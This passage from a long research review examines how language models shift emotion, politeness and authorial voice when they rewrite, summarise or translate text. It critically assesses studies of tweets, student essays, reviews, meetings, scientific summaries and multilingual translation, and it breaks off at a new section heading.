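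The other correction is to fine-tune the rewriting model, or train it further, so that its output is closer in sentiment to human writing. This could help the sender as well as the researcher, and ScienceBlog describes the results as promising. But to preserve tone, the model has to match the sentiment of each message, because it could reproduce the right overall mix of anger and delight while making the wrong messages angry.

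### Essays gain emotional words

Abdulhai and colleagues had a better comparison than the tweet study because they knew how the writers had revised their own drafts. In 2021, before ChatGPT existed, 86 university students drafted opinion pieces on self-driving cars, received written feedback from an expert, and revised their drafts. The researchers gave the same drafts and feedback to GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku.

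The students barely changed the emotional vocabulary of their essays when they revised them, typically moving each category of the NRC list by less than 5%. Models given a general instruction to revise raised the density of positive words by 37% to 54% and of negative words by 24% to 38%. (The claim in the paper's introduction that positive and negative words roughly doubled overstates its results.) Words that the list associates with trust rose by 17% to 53%. The models also cut pronouns by 40% to 60% and increased adjectives by 57% to 90%.

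The rewritten essays used more emotional words, but less of the writers' own voices came through. One student wrote that "we are always looking for the 'next thing'" and joked that self-driving cars might sound like something out of *Back to the Future*. When asked to expand the draft, Gemini wrote of a "relentless pursuit of technological advancement" and dropped the film reference. "Relentless" is stronger than any word it replaced, but few readers would think the student felt more strongly. The increase in emotional vocabulary is well supported, but it probably overstates how much more emotion the essays express.

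The revisions also show signs of a more positive tone. Positive words increased more than negative ones, and some revisions weakened the case against the cars. One student set out four objections before deciding that the benefits outweighed them. GPT-5-mini reduced the objections to a remark that the technology is imperfect and needs development and regulation. Abdulhai and colleagues conclude that models recast arguments in more optimistic terms. That fits this essay, but negative words also became more common, so greater optimism can't fully explain the changes.

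### How much the instruction matters

The most widely noticed finding, that models distort essays even under "minimal" instructions, is weaker than it sounds. The "minimal" prompt told the model to rewrite the essay and keep to a similar word count, which most editors would take as permission to change everything except the length.

Under the "minimal" prompt, the three models changed the vocabulary much more than the students did in their own revisions. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between word frequencies averaged 0.57 to 0.62 for the models, compared with mostly 0.2 to 0.3 for the students. Claude 3.5 Haiku replaced more of the vocabulary under this prompt (0.57) than when told to revise the essay (0.48), perhaps because "rewrite" implies a bigger change than "revise". Pronouns fell by 31% to 56%, and emotional words again became more common. These results show how models respond to an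 everyday request to rewrite something, but they don't show that a model is unable to make small edits.

The prompt "Revise this essay for grammar" is a better test of that. When the models had no expert feedback to follow, it changed the essays far less than the "minimal" prompt did. On one embedding measure, Gemini moved the essays by 0.039 and GPT-5-mini by 0.051, compared with 0.347 and 0.240 under the "minimal" prompt. On a second embedding measure, adding the expert's feedback to the grammar prompt roughly tripled the change, from 0.012 to 0.033 for Gemini and from 0.013 to 0.042 for GPT-5-mini.

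The likely reason is that the two parts of the request conflicted. The prompt called only for grammar corrections, while the feedback called for better claims and evidence. In one case, a student had concluded that "perhaps America is not ready for self-driving cars". Claude 3.5 Haiku made the conclusion firmer by removing "perhaps", and added that the country would not be ready until it could introduce the cars efficiently. That's a failure, but users who ask a model to fix typos in an email don't usually include an expert's criticism of the argument.

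Comparing this with the tweets suggests that writers can better keep their tone by asking a model to fix only the grammar. That request left most of the wording, and therefore its tone, unchanged, while asking a model to rephrase everything changed the sentiment even though the prompt said to keep it. The advantage may depend on the model, however. With older models, *Secret Keepers* (2024) found almost no difference in median similarity to the original between a grammar prompt (0.97) and a request to rephrase (0.96).

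### Why one experiment found less emotion and the other more

The tweet study and the essay study both used word lists (VADER and NRC respectively), so the frequent disagreement between word lists and trained classifiers can't explain their different results. But VADER scores the balance of positive against negative, whereas NRC counts each separately. A text can gain both positive and negative words without changing its balance much.

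Suppose an essay has 4 positive and 4 negative words per hundred. If a model adds 45% to the positive words and 31% to the negative ones, about the middle of the ranges Abdulhai and colleagues report, the essay ends up with 5.8 and 5.2. Its emotional words have risen from 8 to 11 per hundred, but the balance of positive minus negative words has moved only from 0 to 0.6. A researcher could therefore describe the essay as much more emotional or as nearly neutral, depending on which measure they use.

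This explains at most part of the conflict. If a gloomier essay had 3 positive and 6 negative words per hundred, the same percentage increases would raise those figures to 4.4 and 7.9, and the balance would go from −3 to −3.5. The essay would therefore score as slightly more negative, whereas the negative tweets moved toward neutral. Unless the models treated gloomy essays very differently from the average one, the essays and the tweets really did change in different ways.

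The amount of freedom a model has seems to affect how much it changes a text more than the direction of the change. Revising an essay may give a model more room to add things than rephrasing a tweet, but essays gained emotional words even under the "minimal" prompt, where rewriting at the same length is close to rephrasing. The gains were even larger when the models had no feedback to work from. The experiments also used different models, and neither rules out that GPT-5-mini would treat tweets differently from GPT-4.

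The most likely explanation is that the source texts differ. People usually tweet about the climate or review a product because they feel something about it, while a student writing an opinion piece for a course is trying to sound reasonable. If a model has a usual level of emotional language and pulls every text toward it, the tweets and reviews will lose emotion and the student essays will gain some. For example, if the usual level is 8 emotional words per hundred and a rewrite moves each text halfway there, a tweet with 14 drops to 11 and an essay with 5 rises to 6.5.

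Several results are consistent with this. In the essay experiment, the students' revisions moved their essays in many directions, but all three models moved them in the same direction, into a region of the embedding space where no student's essay had been. In the tweet experiment, the scores bunched together. Xu, Zhu and colleagues had four models continue climate posts from Twitter and Reddit or reply to them, and the models wrote less intensely than people and expressed weaker negative emotion. Those were new texts, so they don't show what rewriting does, but they suggest that models usually write about this topic fairly calmly.

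Neither rewriting experiment directly tests the explanation, which predicts that a bland tweet should gain emotion and a furious essay should lose it. A researcher could test this by having one model rewrite both kinds of text and scoring the originals and rewrites with both lists. Until somebody does, "models neutralise" and "models add emotion" are both too general, because the effect probably depends on how emotional the original is.

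### The author becomes harder to recognise

Readers also learn from the wording of a text what sort of person wrote it. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* tests how much of this information remains after GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and Gemini Pro rewrite a text with neutral instructions such as "rephrase" or "improve clarity".

To measure the effect on style, the researchers took 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 computer science abstracts, all from before ChatGPT. They scored the complexity of each text's writing and compared the variance of the scores before and after a model rewrote the texts. In most combinations of model, prompt and source, the variance fell by about a fifth to a half. The largest fall was for stories that Llama 3 rephrased, from 0.0091 to 0.0045. The variance rose from 0.0090 to 0.0111 when Llama 3 corrected the grammar of the abstracts, though this could be chance.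 The embeddings of the originals and the rewrites were very similar, so a check on content alone would have shown little change.

The researchers then used texts by people whose age, politics, personality or values were on record. They trained classifiers to predict these traits from the original texts and applied the same classifiers to the rewrites. F1 scores fell by about 6 points on average, which matters because the classifiers weren't much better than guessing to begin with. The last column, calculated from the study's figures, gives the share of their lead over guessing that the rewriting removed.

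| Trait | F1, original | F1, rewrite | F1, guessing | Lead lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age group | 0.351 | 0.260 | 0.244 | 85% |
| Moral values | 0.640 | 0.578 | 0.521 | 52% |
| Empathy | 0.657 | 0.603 | 0.541 | 47% |
| Political affiliation | 0.664 | 0.591 | 0.490 | 42% |
| Personality | 0.658 | 0.602 | 0.514 | 39% |
| Gender | 0.694 | 0.623 | 0.495 | 36% |

These losses are an upper estimate of what rewriting removes, because a classifier trained only on human writing may miss cues that the rewrites still contain in another form. A classifier trained on rewrites, or a human reader used to polished messages, might recover some of those cues.

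The errors were also systematic. When given the rewritten texts, the classifiers more often classified authors as Democrats, men, older people and people with strong moral concerns, and less often as empathic or extraverted. The shift toward "Democrat" was very large, at 1.35 standard deviations. As with the predictions of age, human readers might not draw the same conclusions.

The results for emotion words are the most relevant to tone. Men and women differed in their use of negative emotion words by 0.25 standard deviations in the original texts, but by only 0.09 in the rewrites, which is too small to distinguish from zero. People who scored high on neuroticism, a tendency to worry and feel bad, still used more negative emotion words than others after rewriting, with a correlation of 0.199 compared with 0.190 before. The model may still have weakened their expressions of worry, because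 the correlation would stay the same if it toned down everyone's writing equally.

*The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* lists many other links between words and traits that rewriting "erased", but some of these weakened only slightly. For example, people who valued loyalty used more words about friends, with a correlation of 0.075 in the originals and 0.060 in the rewrites. Only the first correlation is statistically significant, but the difference between them is tiny. The overall drop in accuracy is better evidence than a count of the links that lost significance.

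### Making a message more formal

Making a text more formal seems bound to soften it, because formal writing favours hedges and distance and rarely includes swearing. In *Casual as an Anchor*, a study of how models turn informal sentences into formal ones, Yu, Koh and colleagues (2026) report that the change often weakened the emotional tone.

Their examples are convincing. GPT-4.1-nano turned "good god how old are you" into "One may wonder about the age of the individual in question," which loses the astonishment and no longer addresses the person. A smaller model, T5-large, turned "No way im 5'4 and he's 6'2" into a plain statement of the two heights. But the prompt for GPT-4.1-nano defined formal sentences as ones with hedges, passives and nouns in place of verbs, and hedging softens a sentence. A model that turned the tenant's "Fix it today" into something like "It would be appreciated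 if a repair could be arranged today" would therefore be following its instructions.

The numbers are much less convincing than the examples. Yu and colleagues used a classifier to count how often GPT-4o's rewriting changed a sentence's sentiment. It did so in 14% to 24.5% of cases, depending on the setting, with the largest share in social media and chat. However, the prompts printed for this analysis are for turning formal sentences into informal ones, and one includes a request for strong emotional expressions. The classifier also has only two labels, positive and negative, so it can't detect a change from fury to annoyance. In the chat setting, 37 of the 49 changes were towards negative, as were 36 of 43 in the professional setting. If anything, this suggests that informal rewrites add negativity.

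In one of the paper's examples, the source is a neutral news sentence about Tony Blair meeting a minister in his role as peace envoy. The informal rewrite calls him "shady Blair" and says that he was "just messing around" in the job. Nobody had asked for an opinion of Blair, but the model apparently added contempt as part of making the language casual.

The usual training data for making sentences formal consists of human rewrites, which mostly just remove slang and correct spelling. The formal sentences average 51 characters and the informal ones 56. GPT-4o, working under the stricter definition and with people checking its output, turned casual sentences averaging 53 characters into formal ones averaging 80. When GPT-4o judged 1,000 of the human "formal" rewrites by the strict definition, only 98 passed.

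Yu and colleagues regard this as a flaw in the data, because models that learn from it never produce truly formal prose. But it seems sensible as a human baseline for tone. Someone who asks a colleague to make a text message more formal usually wants it to be presentable, and would be surprised by a phrase like "the individual in question".

There is also a trade-off between changing the style and keeping the meaning. Three people judged whether rewrites that had reached the intended style kept the original meaning. They found that 81% to 85% of GPT-4.1-nano's did, depending on its training. T5-large reached 87.5% after training on the human rewrites, but largely because it copied the source or changed very little, so a high fidelity score is of little use unless the model has also done what the user asked.

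### When one model rewrites another's rewrite

A message may now pass through several models before someone reads it. For example, a tenant's phone might polish her complaint, her landlord's software might summarise it, and an AI assistant might then draft a note to the engineer. Small changes at each step could add up.

In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024), Jérémy Perez and colleagues passed texts through chains of language models, each producing its own version of the previous one's text. The models are now several generations old. The researchers tracked the texts' toxicity, positivity, difficulty and length. Texts that started far apart on these measures tended to move toward common values, which the researchers call attractors. This convergence was stronger for toxicity than for length. It was also stronger when the instructions gave the models more freedom, such as when they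 were asked to write something inspired by the text rather than to rephrase it. For both toxicity and positivity, the outcome depended on the model as well as the starting text.

Simple arithmetic shows why a chain can do more damage than any of its steps would suggest. If each rewrite keeps a share *k* of a text's distance from the attractor, then after *n* rewrites

score = attractor + kⁿ × (original score − attractor)

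Suppose the attractor is neutral, at 0, and each rewrite keeps 80% of a text's distance from it. A furious complaint at −2 moves to −1.6 after one rewrite, a change that a noisy sentiment scorer could easily miss. After three rewrites it is at about −1.0, and after ten it is almost neutral, at about −0.2, although no single rewrite moved it by more than 0.4.

Chains of rewrites also help distinguish the models' effect from regression to the mean, which affects only the first rewrite because researchers don't select the texts again before the second. If the scores keep moving toward neutral after the first rewrite, the models are probably responsible.

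*DSIPA* (2026) describes a detector that makes stylistically altered versions of a text and measures how much the sentiment changes between them. It treats stable sentiment as a sign that a model wrote the text. We would expect this stability if model-written text is already close to an attractor, so that further rewriting changes it little. In that case, *k* is small, and most of the loss happens the first time a model rewrites a person's words. The app on the tenant's phone would then cause more of the loss than the two programs after it, at least if all three change text in similar ways.

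### Cause, and what the writer would have accepted

Rewriting experiments are much better at establishing cause than studies of how people's writing changes over time. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* also includes a study of the second kind, which followed Reddit stories, local news articles and computer science abstracts from 2018 to 2023 or 2024. After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the complexity of the writing became less varied in all three. But the abstracts had been growing more alike before then, and for the news articles, the amount of AI-written text didn't predict the later decline. The people who post on a site, its topics and its rules also change. None of this can explain a fall in variance when a model rewrites a fixed set of old stories.

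These experiments leave out the writer's reaction. The researcher chooses the prompt, takes the model's first answer and scores it, but a real writer might reject the answer, restore a sentence or ask for something angrier. Someone who tweeted in a temper may be glad of the calmer version, and a student may want an opinion piece with more force than she gave it. Even writers who notice the change may not mind it. In a separate trial by Abdulhai and colleagues, people who relied heavily on a model felt that their essays were less in their own voice but were about as satisfied with them as people who wrote alone.

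The students' own revisions show only how much each student chose to change with an expert's advice and the time available. People often ask for help because they want changes they couldn't make themselves, so a heavy edit may be what they hoped for. To find out whether it is, researchers would have to show writers the rewrite beside the original and ask which one they would send.

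## Summarisation experiments: what is lost when words are condensed

A model that rewrites a complaint can keep every angry word if the new version is as long as the old one. A model that summarises it has to leave most of the words out, and the words that carry feeling are often the easiest to spare. Suppose the tenant leaves a voicemail:

> Hi, it's me again. The heater's still dead. Nine days now. Nine days! I called Monday, I called Thursday, y'all said somebody was coming and nobody came. I'm sitting here in my coat. Look, I don't like being rude, I always pay on time, but I got a baby in here. Please. Somebody's got to come today.

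A clerk with room for about fifteen words might write "Heater out nine days. Two calls, nobody came. Baby in flat. Wants repair today." This omits the second "Nine days!", the aside about the coat, "still" and "Look", which the engineer doesn't need but which together make her sound exasperated. The clerk also drops "Please" and "I don't like being rude", so the note loses her effort to stay civil as well as her anger.

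Language models usually write *abstractive* summaries, which use new sentences, rather than *extractive* ones, which copy sentences from the source. Copying keeps the speaker's words but not necessarily her tone. On its own, "Nine days! Somebody's got to come today" sounds sharper than the whole voicemail, and "Look, I don't like being rude" sounds meeker. If a program copied the sarcastic "Real nice" from her earlier text message without the sentence before it, it would read as praise. An abstractive summary can avoid this by stating that she is angry, but it can also replace her words with milder ones.

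Shortening also complicates measurement. If a 600-word complaint contains 30 angry words and its 60-word summary contains 3, angry words make up 5% of both, so measuring their density would show no change. A reader may well still find the summary less angry, because it contains fewer angry words.

### How often a summary's sentiment differs from its source

The sentiment of a summary differed from that of its source in 26.42% of cases, on average over six models, in an experiment by Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*. The sources were 1,000 interviews from the American broadcasters NPR and CNN and 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics. GPT-4o-mini labelled each source and each summary positive, neutral or negative, and the researchers counted how often the two labels differed. (They call this a change of "framing", but the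 labels are ordinary sentiment labels.)

The average covers a wide range. GPT-3.5-turbo and two Llama 3 models changed the label of 14.5% to 16% of the reviews, while Phi-3-mini, a very small model, changed 34.5%. All four changed the label of between 21.9% and 26.2% of the interviews. Alessa and colleagues later added two newer models, Qwen3-4B and Gemma 3 27B, which changed 27.8% and 26.5% of the reviews, and 45.9% and 41.9% of the interviews. The newer models' summaries were closer to the sources on an embedding measure than the older models' were, so leaving out more content probably doesn't explain the higher rates. All six models are far behind the best models of late 2026, and it's unclear from these results whether the rate has kept rising.

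An earlier version of the paper, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (2025), gives the direction of change for the four older models. Averaged over them, the shares of all summaries are:

| Change of label | Interviews | Reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Negative to neutral | 10.8% | 4.3% |
| Positive to neutral | 2.2% | 10.4% |
| Neutral to negative | 7.9% | 0.6% |
| Neutral to positive | 2.5% | 2.1% |
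| Negative to positive | 0.3% | 1.8% |
| Positive to negative | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| Total | 23.8% | 20.0% |

The reviews look flattened, since about 15% of their summaries moved to neutral and under 3% moved away from it. This agrees with what Wang and colleagues found when GPT-4 rephrased Amazon reviews. The pattern is less one-sided for the interviews, where 13% of summaries moved to neutral and 10% moved away from it, mostly to negative. This may be because a long interview about a disaster includes greetings, thanks and background, while its summary contains little but the disaster. The summary could then get a negative label even though nobody in it sounds more upset than before.

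Alessa and colleagues' conclusion that models play down positive sentiment doesn't follow from these review figures, which are shares of all summaries, not of the positive or negative ones. Amazon reviews are mostly positive, so there is more praise to lose. If 750 of the 1,000 reviews were positive and 150 negative, the models would have neutralised 14% of the praise and 29% of the complaints, and softening would be the better description.

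Some of the changes are probably labelling errors. GPT-4o-mini's ratings matched the customers' own star ratings for 92% of 500 reviews. If it mislabels 8% of texts, and its errors on a review and on the summary are independent, about 15% of the pairs will have different labels even if every summary is perfect. That is roughly the rate of label changes found for GPT-3.5-turbo and the Llama models. The errors are unlikely to be fully independent, since hard-to-label reviews often have hard-to-label summaries, so the share of pairs that differ because of labelling errors is probably below 15%. This share is harder to estimate for the interviews, which have no star ratings to check against.

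Even a correctly detected change may be harmless. In one review, a customer writes three times that she loves something about a Samsung tablet, then lists its faults, calls herself disappointed and says she is returning it. GPT-3.5-turbo's summary, also in the first person, says she enjoyed the tablet, then describes the faults and the return. GPT-4o-mini labelled the review neutral and the summary negative. The summary conveys her verdict fairly, and arguably more clearly than she did. It is less faithful to her feelings, because it reduces her three statements of love to mild enjoyment and omits her disappointment, but the change of label from neutral to negative doesn't reveal this.

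Telling the models to preserve the original sentiment made little consistent difference. On the reviews, Phi-3-mini's rate fell from 34.5% to 25.5%, but the smaller Llama model's rose from 14.9% to 24.0%. On the interviews, the instruction lowered the rates of these two models and the larger Llama by about one percentage point each. The best result for the larger Llama on reviews came from making negative words less probable as it wrote, which reduced its rate from 14.5% to 13.6%. But this method is poorly suited to preserving complaints, and it raised the rate on the interviews.

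UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* reports that people were more willing to buy a product after reading a summary that had changed a review's sentiment.

### Shortened texts in eight languages

Krasitskii (2026), in *Multilingual sentiment analysis of summarized texts*, shortened texts in eight languages to 30% of their length and tested whether a classifier could still tell the positive ones from the negative ones. The extractive summaries came from two standard methods that rank sentences, one by how distinctive their words are and the other by how similar they are to the rest of the text. The abstractive ones came from T5 and BART, small models from before ChatGPT. The classifier's accuracy fell in every language:

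| Language | Full text | Summary | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 92.15% | 89.55% | 2.6 |
| German | 89.55% | 86.25% | 3.3 |
| French | 88.25% | 85.65% | 2.6 |
| Spanish | 87.05% | 83.55% | 3.5 |
| Italian | 86.35% | 82.75% | 3.6 |
| Finnish | 84.35% | 77.45% | 6.9 |
| Hungarian | 83.55% | 76.05% | 7.5 |
| Arabic | 81.75% | 75.65% | 6.1 |

Krasitskii says the losses are larger in Finnish, Hungarian and Arabic because these languages express more through word endings and other changes inside words, which a model can easily drop when it rephrases. One Finnish reviewer wrote that a film was good, after all, but boring. The abstractive summary, "The film was good," dropped both "but boring" and the suffix *-han*, which had made the praise sound grudging.

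But the kind of text also differs between the languages. The English sources are film reviews, which can run to several paragraphs, and the Arabic ones are tweets. Thirty percent of a review is a short paragraph, compared with a few words for a tweet, so Arabic might have lost more even if its grammar were as simple as that of English, and "but boring" would be easy to drop in English too.

The comparison between summary types is less reliable. Krasitskii reports that extractive summaries preserved sentiment better, losing 2.9 to 6.8 points in Finnish, Hungarian and Arabic, while abstractive ones lost 6.9 to 10.3. Yet the paper also puts the abstractive loss in Arabic at 6.1 points, which is outside that range. It gives the abstractive loss in English as 3.6 points in one place and 6.5 in another, and in Finnish as 6.9 or 8.5. The table of results above doesn't name a method, and the paper's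 text treats the table's accuracy figures as extractive for English but abstractive for Arabic. Copied sentences plausibly keep more of the sentiment than new ones, but these numbers are weak evidence of how much more.

Krasitskii also tried a hybrid method, which picks out the phrases that carry sentiment and discourages the model from changing them as it rephrases the rest. In Arabic, accuracy was 78.85% with the hybrid and 75.65% with ordinary abstractive summaries. In a German example, a reviewer called a film truly excellent, although the plot wasn't perfect, and the hybrid summary was "Film war wirklich hervorragend" ("Film was truly excellent"). The sentiment counts as preserved because both versions are positive, but the summary omits the reviewer's reservation about the plot, which is a small case of brightening.

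### Following each speaker's feelings through a conversation

A single emotion label for a whole conversation doesn't show who felt what, or when. In *Dialogue Summarization with Emotion Dynamics Using Topic- and Participant-Centric Decomposition*, Xiang, Neerincx and Tan (2026) tried to make summaries that preserve how each participant's emotions change, for example from frustration to sadness to relief. They used two collections of recordings. IEMOCAP consists of 150 emotional conversations between two actors, in which people have labelled the emotion of each utterance. From AMI they took 26 four-person work meetings, which have no emotion labels, so they used a model called Emotion-LLaMA to generate them from the speakers' words, voices and faces.

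Their system works in stages. It divides the conversation by topic and, separately, by participant. A small Llama model summarises each piece and then merges the pieces into one summary. To score the result, another copy of Llama lists the emotions that the summary attributes to each person, and the researchers compare this list with the labels on the original utterances, ignoring immediate repeats:

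sequence match = 1 − (changes needed to turn one list into the other / length of the longer list)

If a speaker goes from frustration to sadness to excitement and the summary mentions only sadness and excitement, inserting frustration would correct the summary's list, so the score is 1 − 1/3, or 0.67. Another score, overlap, is the share of the speaker's emotions and short sequences of emotions that also appear in the summary's list.

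Xiang and colleagues varied whether the model received the emotion labels along with the words, and whether they asked it outright to preserve the emotional course. The results for the larger of their two models, Llama 3.1 8B, were:

| What the model received | Acted conversations: sequence match | Overlap | Meetings: sequence match | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words only | 0.214 | 0.382 | 0.065 | 0.377 |
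| Words and the request | 0.225 | 0.353 | 0.082 | 0.437 |
| Words and emotion labels | 0.263 | 0.470 | 0.077 | 0.365 |
| Words, labels and the request | 0.286 | 0.468 | 0.106 | 0.540 |

In the acted conversations, the labels helped, but the request alone did almost nothing, with sequence match rising slightly and overlap falling. The instruction to "keep the original sentiment" failed in a similar way in the rewriting and review experiments. In the meetings, the request alone helped more than the labels alone. The meetings are the weaker test, though, because their labels come from a model that tends to choose "neutral" and "happiness". Nearly all the changes of emotion it found were between these two, so a summary could score well by mentioning that people were sometimes cheerful.

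Emotion labels helped much less when a model supplied them. When Xiang and colleagues replaced the human labels in the acted conversations with Emotion-LLaMA's, sequence match fell from 0.286 to 0.221, barely above the 0.214 for words alone. A product that summarises calls would normally have only machine labels, and it might turn a wrong one into a plain statement that the customer was happy.

The low scores are partly due to the short length of the summaries. Speakers in the meetings changed emotion about 20 times on average, which makes a sequence of about 21 emotions. A summary that mentions three of them, correctly and in order, can score at best 3/21, or 0.14, so 0.106 is not bad. Merging also lowered the sequence match. The topic summaries of the acted conversations scored 0.489 before the final merge, and a merged summary built from them alone scored 0.286. The labels and the request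 affected the scores for factual content much less than the emotion scores, so a system tuned only for content could lose the sequence of emotions without its developers noticing.

Even in the best case, a summary only describes the speaker's tone. In one of the system's summaries, a speaker "starts by expressing sadness" about a coming deployment and later becomes excited about the future. That is useful to a colleague who missed the conversation, but they don't learn whether the speaker sobbed or sighed. For the tenant's voicemail, "Tenant is frustrated" would get full marks whether she was shouting or barely annoyed.

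### Claims that come out stronger than the speaker made them

Condensing a text can also broaden its claims. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts. Most models drew broader conclusions than the scientists had, even when prompted to be accurate. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B did so in 26% to 73% of cases, and newer models tended to do worse than older ones.

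Models probably lose qualifications the same way they lose emotion, by cutting the words that seem least informative. This can turn "In this trial of 40 adults, the drug appeared to reduce pain" into "The drug reduces pain", which removes the limits on the claim. But saving space can't be the whole explanation, because "reduced pain" is as long as "reduces pain" and is a much narrower claim.

Hedges and intensifiers are short and easy to drop, so a summary can make a person sound both calmer and more certain. Suppose the tenant had said, "I'm really, really scared that maybe the cold is what's making my baby cough." A summary that reads "Cold flat has made baby ill" leaves out her fear and her doubt. An office that later learns the baby had caught a cold at nursery may conclude that she exaggerated, when in fact the model dropped her "maybe".

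The overstatement Peters and Chin-Yee found is not quite dramatising, because they measured how broad the claims were rather than how emotional they sounded, and scientific papers contain little emotion to begin with. Some of the interviews that went from neutral to negative in the experiment by Alessa and colleagues may have been dramatised, but three labels can't distinguish a more emotional summary from one that merely concentrates on a grim subject. The evidence that models overstate claims is strong, but neither result establishes that their summaries make people sound more upset than they were.

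### Requests, refusals and sarcasm

These experiments use sentiment labels, emotion lists and the breadth of scientific claims as their measures. A summary could do well on all of them and still lose the speaker's intent, which none of the experiments tests.

A manager might ask for a product by March and an engineer might reply, "I'd be a bit nervous about promising that." Colleagues who know her will take this as a refusal. The minutes might read "Engineering expressed some concern about the March date" or, worse, "March date agreed, with some concern." All three versions are mildly negative, and an emotion classifier would probably label the engineer neutral in each. The broader-claims test wouldn't detect the change in meaning either, because she made no general claim.

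Abstractive summaries usually turn direct speech into reported speech, so the summariser has to choose a reporting verb. If the summariser writes that a tenant "asked", "demanded" or "threatened", the verb specifies how forceful she was, which her own words may have left unclear. The summariser also has to choose between copying sarcasm, which readers may take literally, and replacing it with a plain complaint.

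A fairly simple test would be to ask the speakers in a set of recorded meetings what they had requested, refused, promised or meant as a joke, then give the summaries to people who weren't there and ask them the same questions. The share of matching answers, calculated separately for requests, refusals and jokes, would measure how well the summaries preserved intent.

### Loss from length and loss from the model's preferences

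A summary may be calmer than its source because there was no room for the anger, or because the model tends to use calm wording, perhaps as a result of preference training. The experiments on sentiment and emotional course can't separate these causes. Krasitskii fixed the length of the summaries but, like Xiang and colleagues, had no human ones to compare them with. Alessa and colleagues allowed up to 500 tokens per summary, and their general prompts didn't specify a length, so a model might have changed more labels only because its summaries were shorter.

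The need to shorten may be only part of the reason summaries lose the tone of the original. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4 flattened tweets when it rephrased them without having to shorten them. *News is More than a Collection of Facts* (2025) presents a method that keeps more of journalists' morally charged wording in news summaries than existing methods do, without lowering overall quality. If its summaries are no longer than the others, the existing methods were leaving out wording they had room to keep.

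Human summaries of the same length would give a direct answer. Suppose people and a model each condense the same complaints to 30 words for the same reader, and fresh raters score the anger in all the versions:

total loss = (source − human summary) + (human summary − model summary)

Suppose the complaints average 8 out of 10 for anger, the human summaries 5 and the model's summaries 4. The model lost 4 points, but people lost 3 doing the same task, so only 1 point is due to the model itself. Repeating this with summaries of 60 and 120 words would show whether the model uses the extra room to restore the anger, as a person presumably would, or to add more facts.

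A reviewer of the paper by Alessa and colleagues objected that it lacked a comparison with human summarisers, and that some shifts of tone may be reasonable editorial judgement. Alessa and colleagues agreed that their study can't establish whether models do better or worse than people. But they replied that companies use models to summarise more text than people feasibly could, so what matters is whether the models' changes are acceptable. That is a fair point for a shop deciding whether to put summaries on its website, but it doesn't help a developer who wants to reduce the loss. If most of the loss comes from the summaries being short, the remedy is to make them longer, and retraining the model would achieve little.

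## Translation experiments: politeness, formality and emotion across languages

A model that rewrites or summarises a message can always reuse the sender's words, but a translator has to replace all of them, and the nearest equivalent may strike the reader differently. In the earlier example, an American student's use of her professor's first name was polite in English but slightly rude in Japanese. Copying the tone word for word is also often impossible, because the other language requires choices that English doesn't. A French translator has to choose between the familiar *tu* and the formal *vous* for "you", and a Japanese translator has to choose a level of politeness for almost every verb.

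A literal translation can also lose the speaker's intent. Tenzer, Abidi and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Designing LLMs for cultural sensitivity*, give the example of a Japanese employee who answers "It is possible" when asked whether a report will be ready by five. She may be signalling doubt, but an American who reads the literal translation will expect the report at five.

### Whether polite messages stay polite

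Havaldar and colleagues tested whether translation preserves politeness, using messages between Wikipedia editors in English, Spanish, Japanese and Chinese. They had six systems translate the messages between these languages, and scored the sources and translations with their politeness scorers. Each language had its own scorer, because a single one would judge the use of a first name by the same norms in English and Japanese. Style alignment is the correlation between the source and translation scores.

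They did the same for intimacy in social media posts and for formality in posts from Yahoo Answers. The best system, Google Translate, averaged 0.58 over all styles and language pairs, where 1 would mean that translations differ in style exactly as their sources do. At 0.58, the source's style accounts for only about a third of the variation in the translations' style (0.58² ≈ 0.34). Alignment was worst for translations into Japanese, Chinese and Brazilian Portuguese.

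Correlation doesn't show whether translation narrows the range of politeness, so Havaldar and colleagues also compared the spread of politeness scores. The standard deviations were 0.23, 0.20 and 0.20 for messages by native speakers of Spanish, Japanese and Chinese, and 0.17, 0.09 and 0.13 for English messages translated into those languages. Very rude and very polite messages were fairly common in native writing but rare among the translations.

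In one of their examples, a Japanese editor is annoyed that someone wants him to take down a request for comments that he didn't post. He writes *komarimasu*, literally "I am troubled", which Japanese speakers use to object. GPT-4's translation, "I'm in trouble if I'm asked to remove it", sounds more like a plea. On a scale from 0 (rude) to 1 (polite), the source scored 0.25 and the translation 0.57.

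Developers who rely on the usual quality metrics would not notice such changes. Havaldar and colleagues scored the same translations with two of these metrics, GEMBA and CometKiwi. The metrics' scores agreed well with each other, but their correlations with style alignment were negative or too small to distinguish from zero.

### Asking for the right tone, and showing examples of it

Users can ask a model to keep the tone, an instruction that did little in the experiments on rewriting tweets and summarising reviews. It worked better here, at least for GPT-4. Havaldar and colleagues wrote a prompt that named the style to preserve and explained that a word-for-word translation might change it. They also built a method called RASTA, which shows the model how native speakers write at the same level of politeness. These are the average alignment scores for GPT-4:

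| Style | Plain prompt | "Preserve style" prompt | RASTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politeness | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Intimacy | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| Formality | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.75 |

RASTA has to find suitable examples first. Suppose the message is a very polite one in English that needs translating into Japanese. The method takes the average embedding of very polite texts by Japanese writers, and the average embedding of very polite English texts that a model has translated into Japanese. The difference between them shows how translations at this level of politeness depart from native writing:

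shift = average of native texts − average of translated texts

The method adds this shift to the embedding of the new message and finds the five native Japanese texts closest to the result. These go into the prompt as examples, along with the message and its politeness score. Including the score makes the gain harder to interpret, because GPT-4 might have done better with the score alone, without the examples.

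The improvement also looks smaller to people than to the scorers. Havaldar and colleagues asked 18 bilingual people to choose between RASTA's translations and those from the "preserve style" prompt. The majority preferred RASTA for 61% of the texts on politeness and 63% on formality, but the judges agreed with one another only weakly. With a smaller model, Llama 3.2 11B, the method made the translations worse. The model copied information from the examples into its translations, which would be worse for a user than a flat translation, and its GEMBA score on the formality texts fell from 93 to 73.

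### American emails in Japanese

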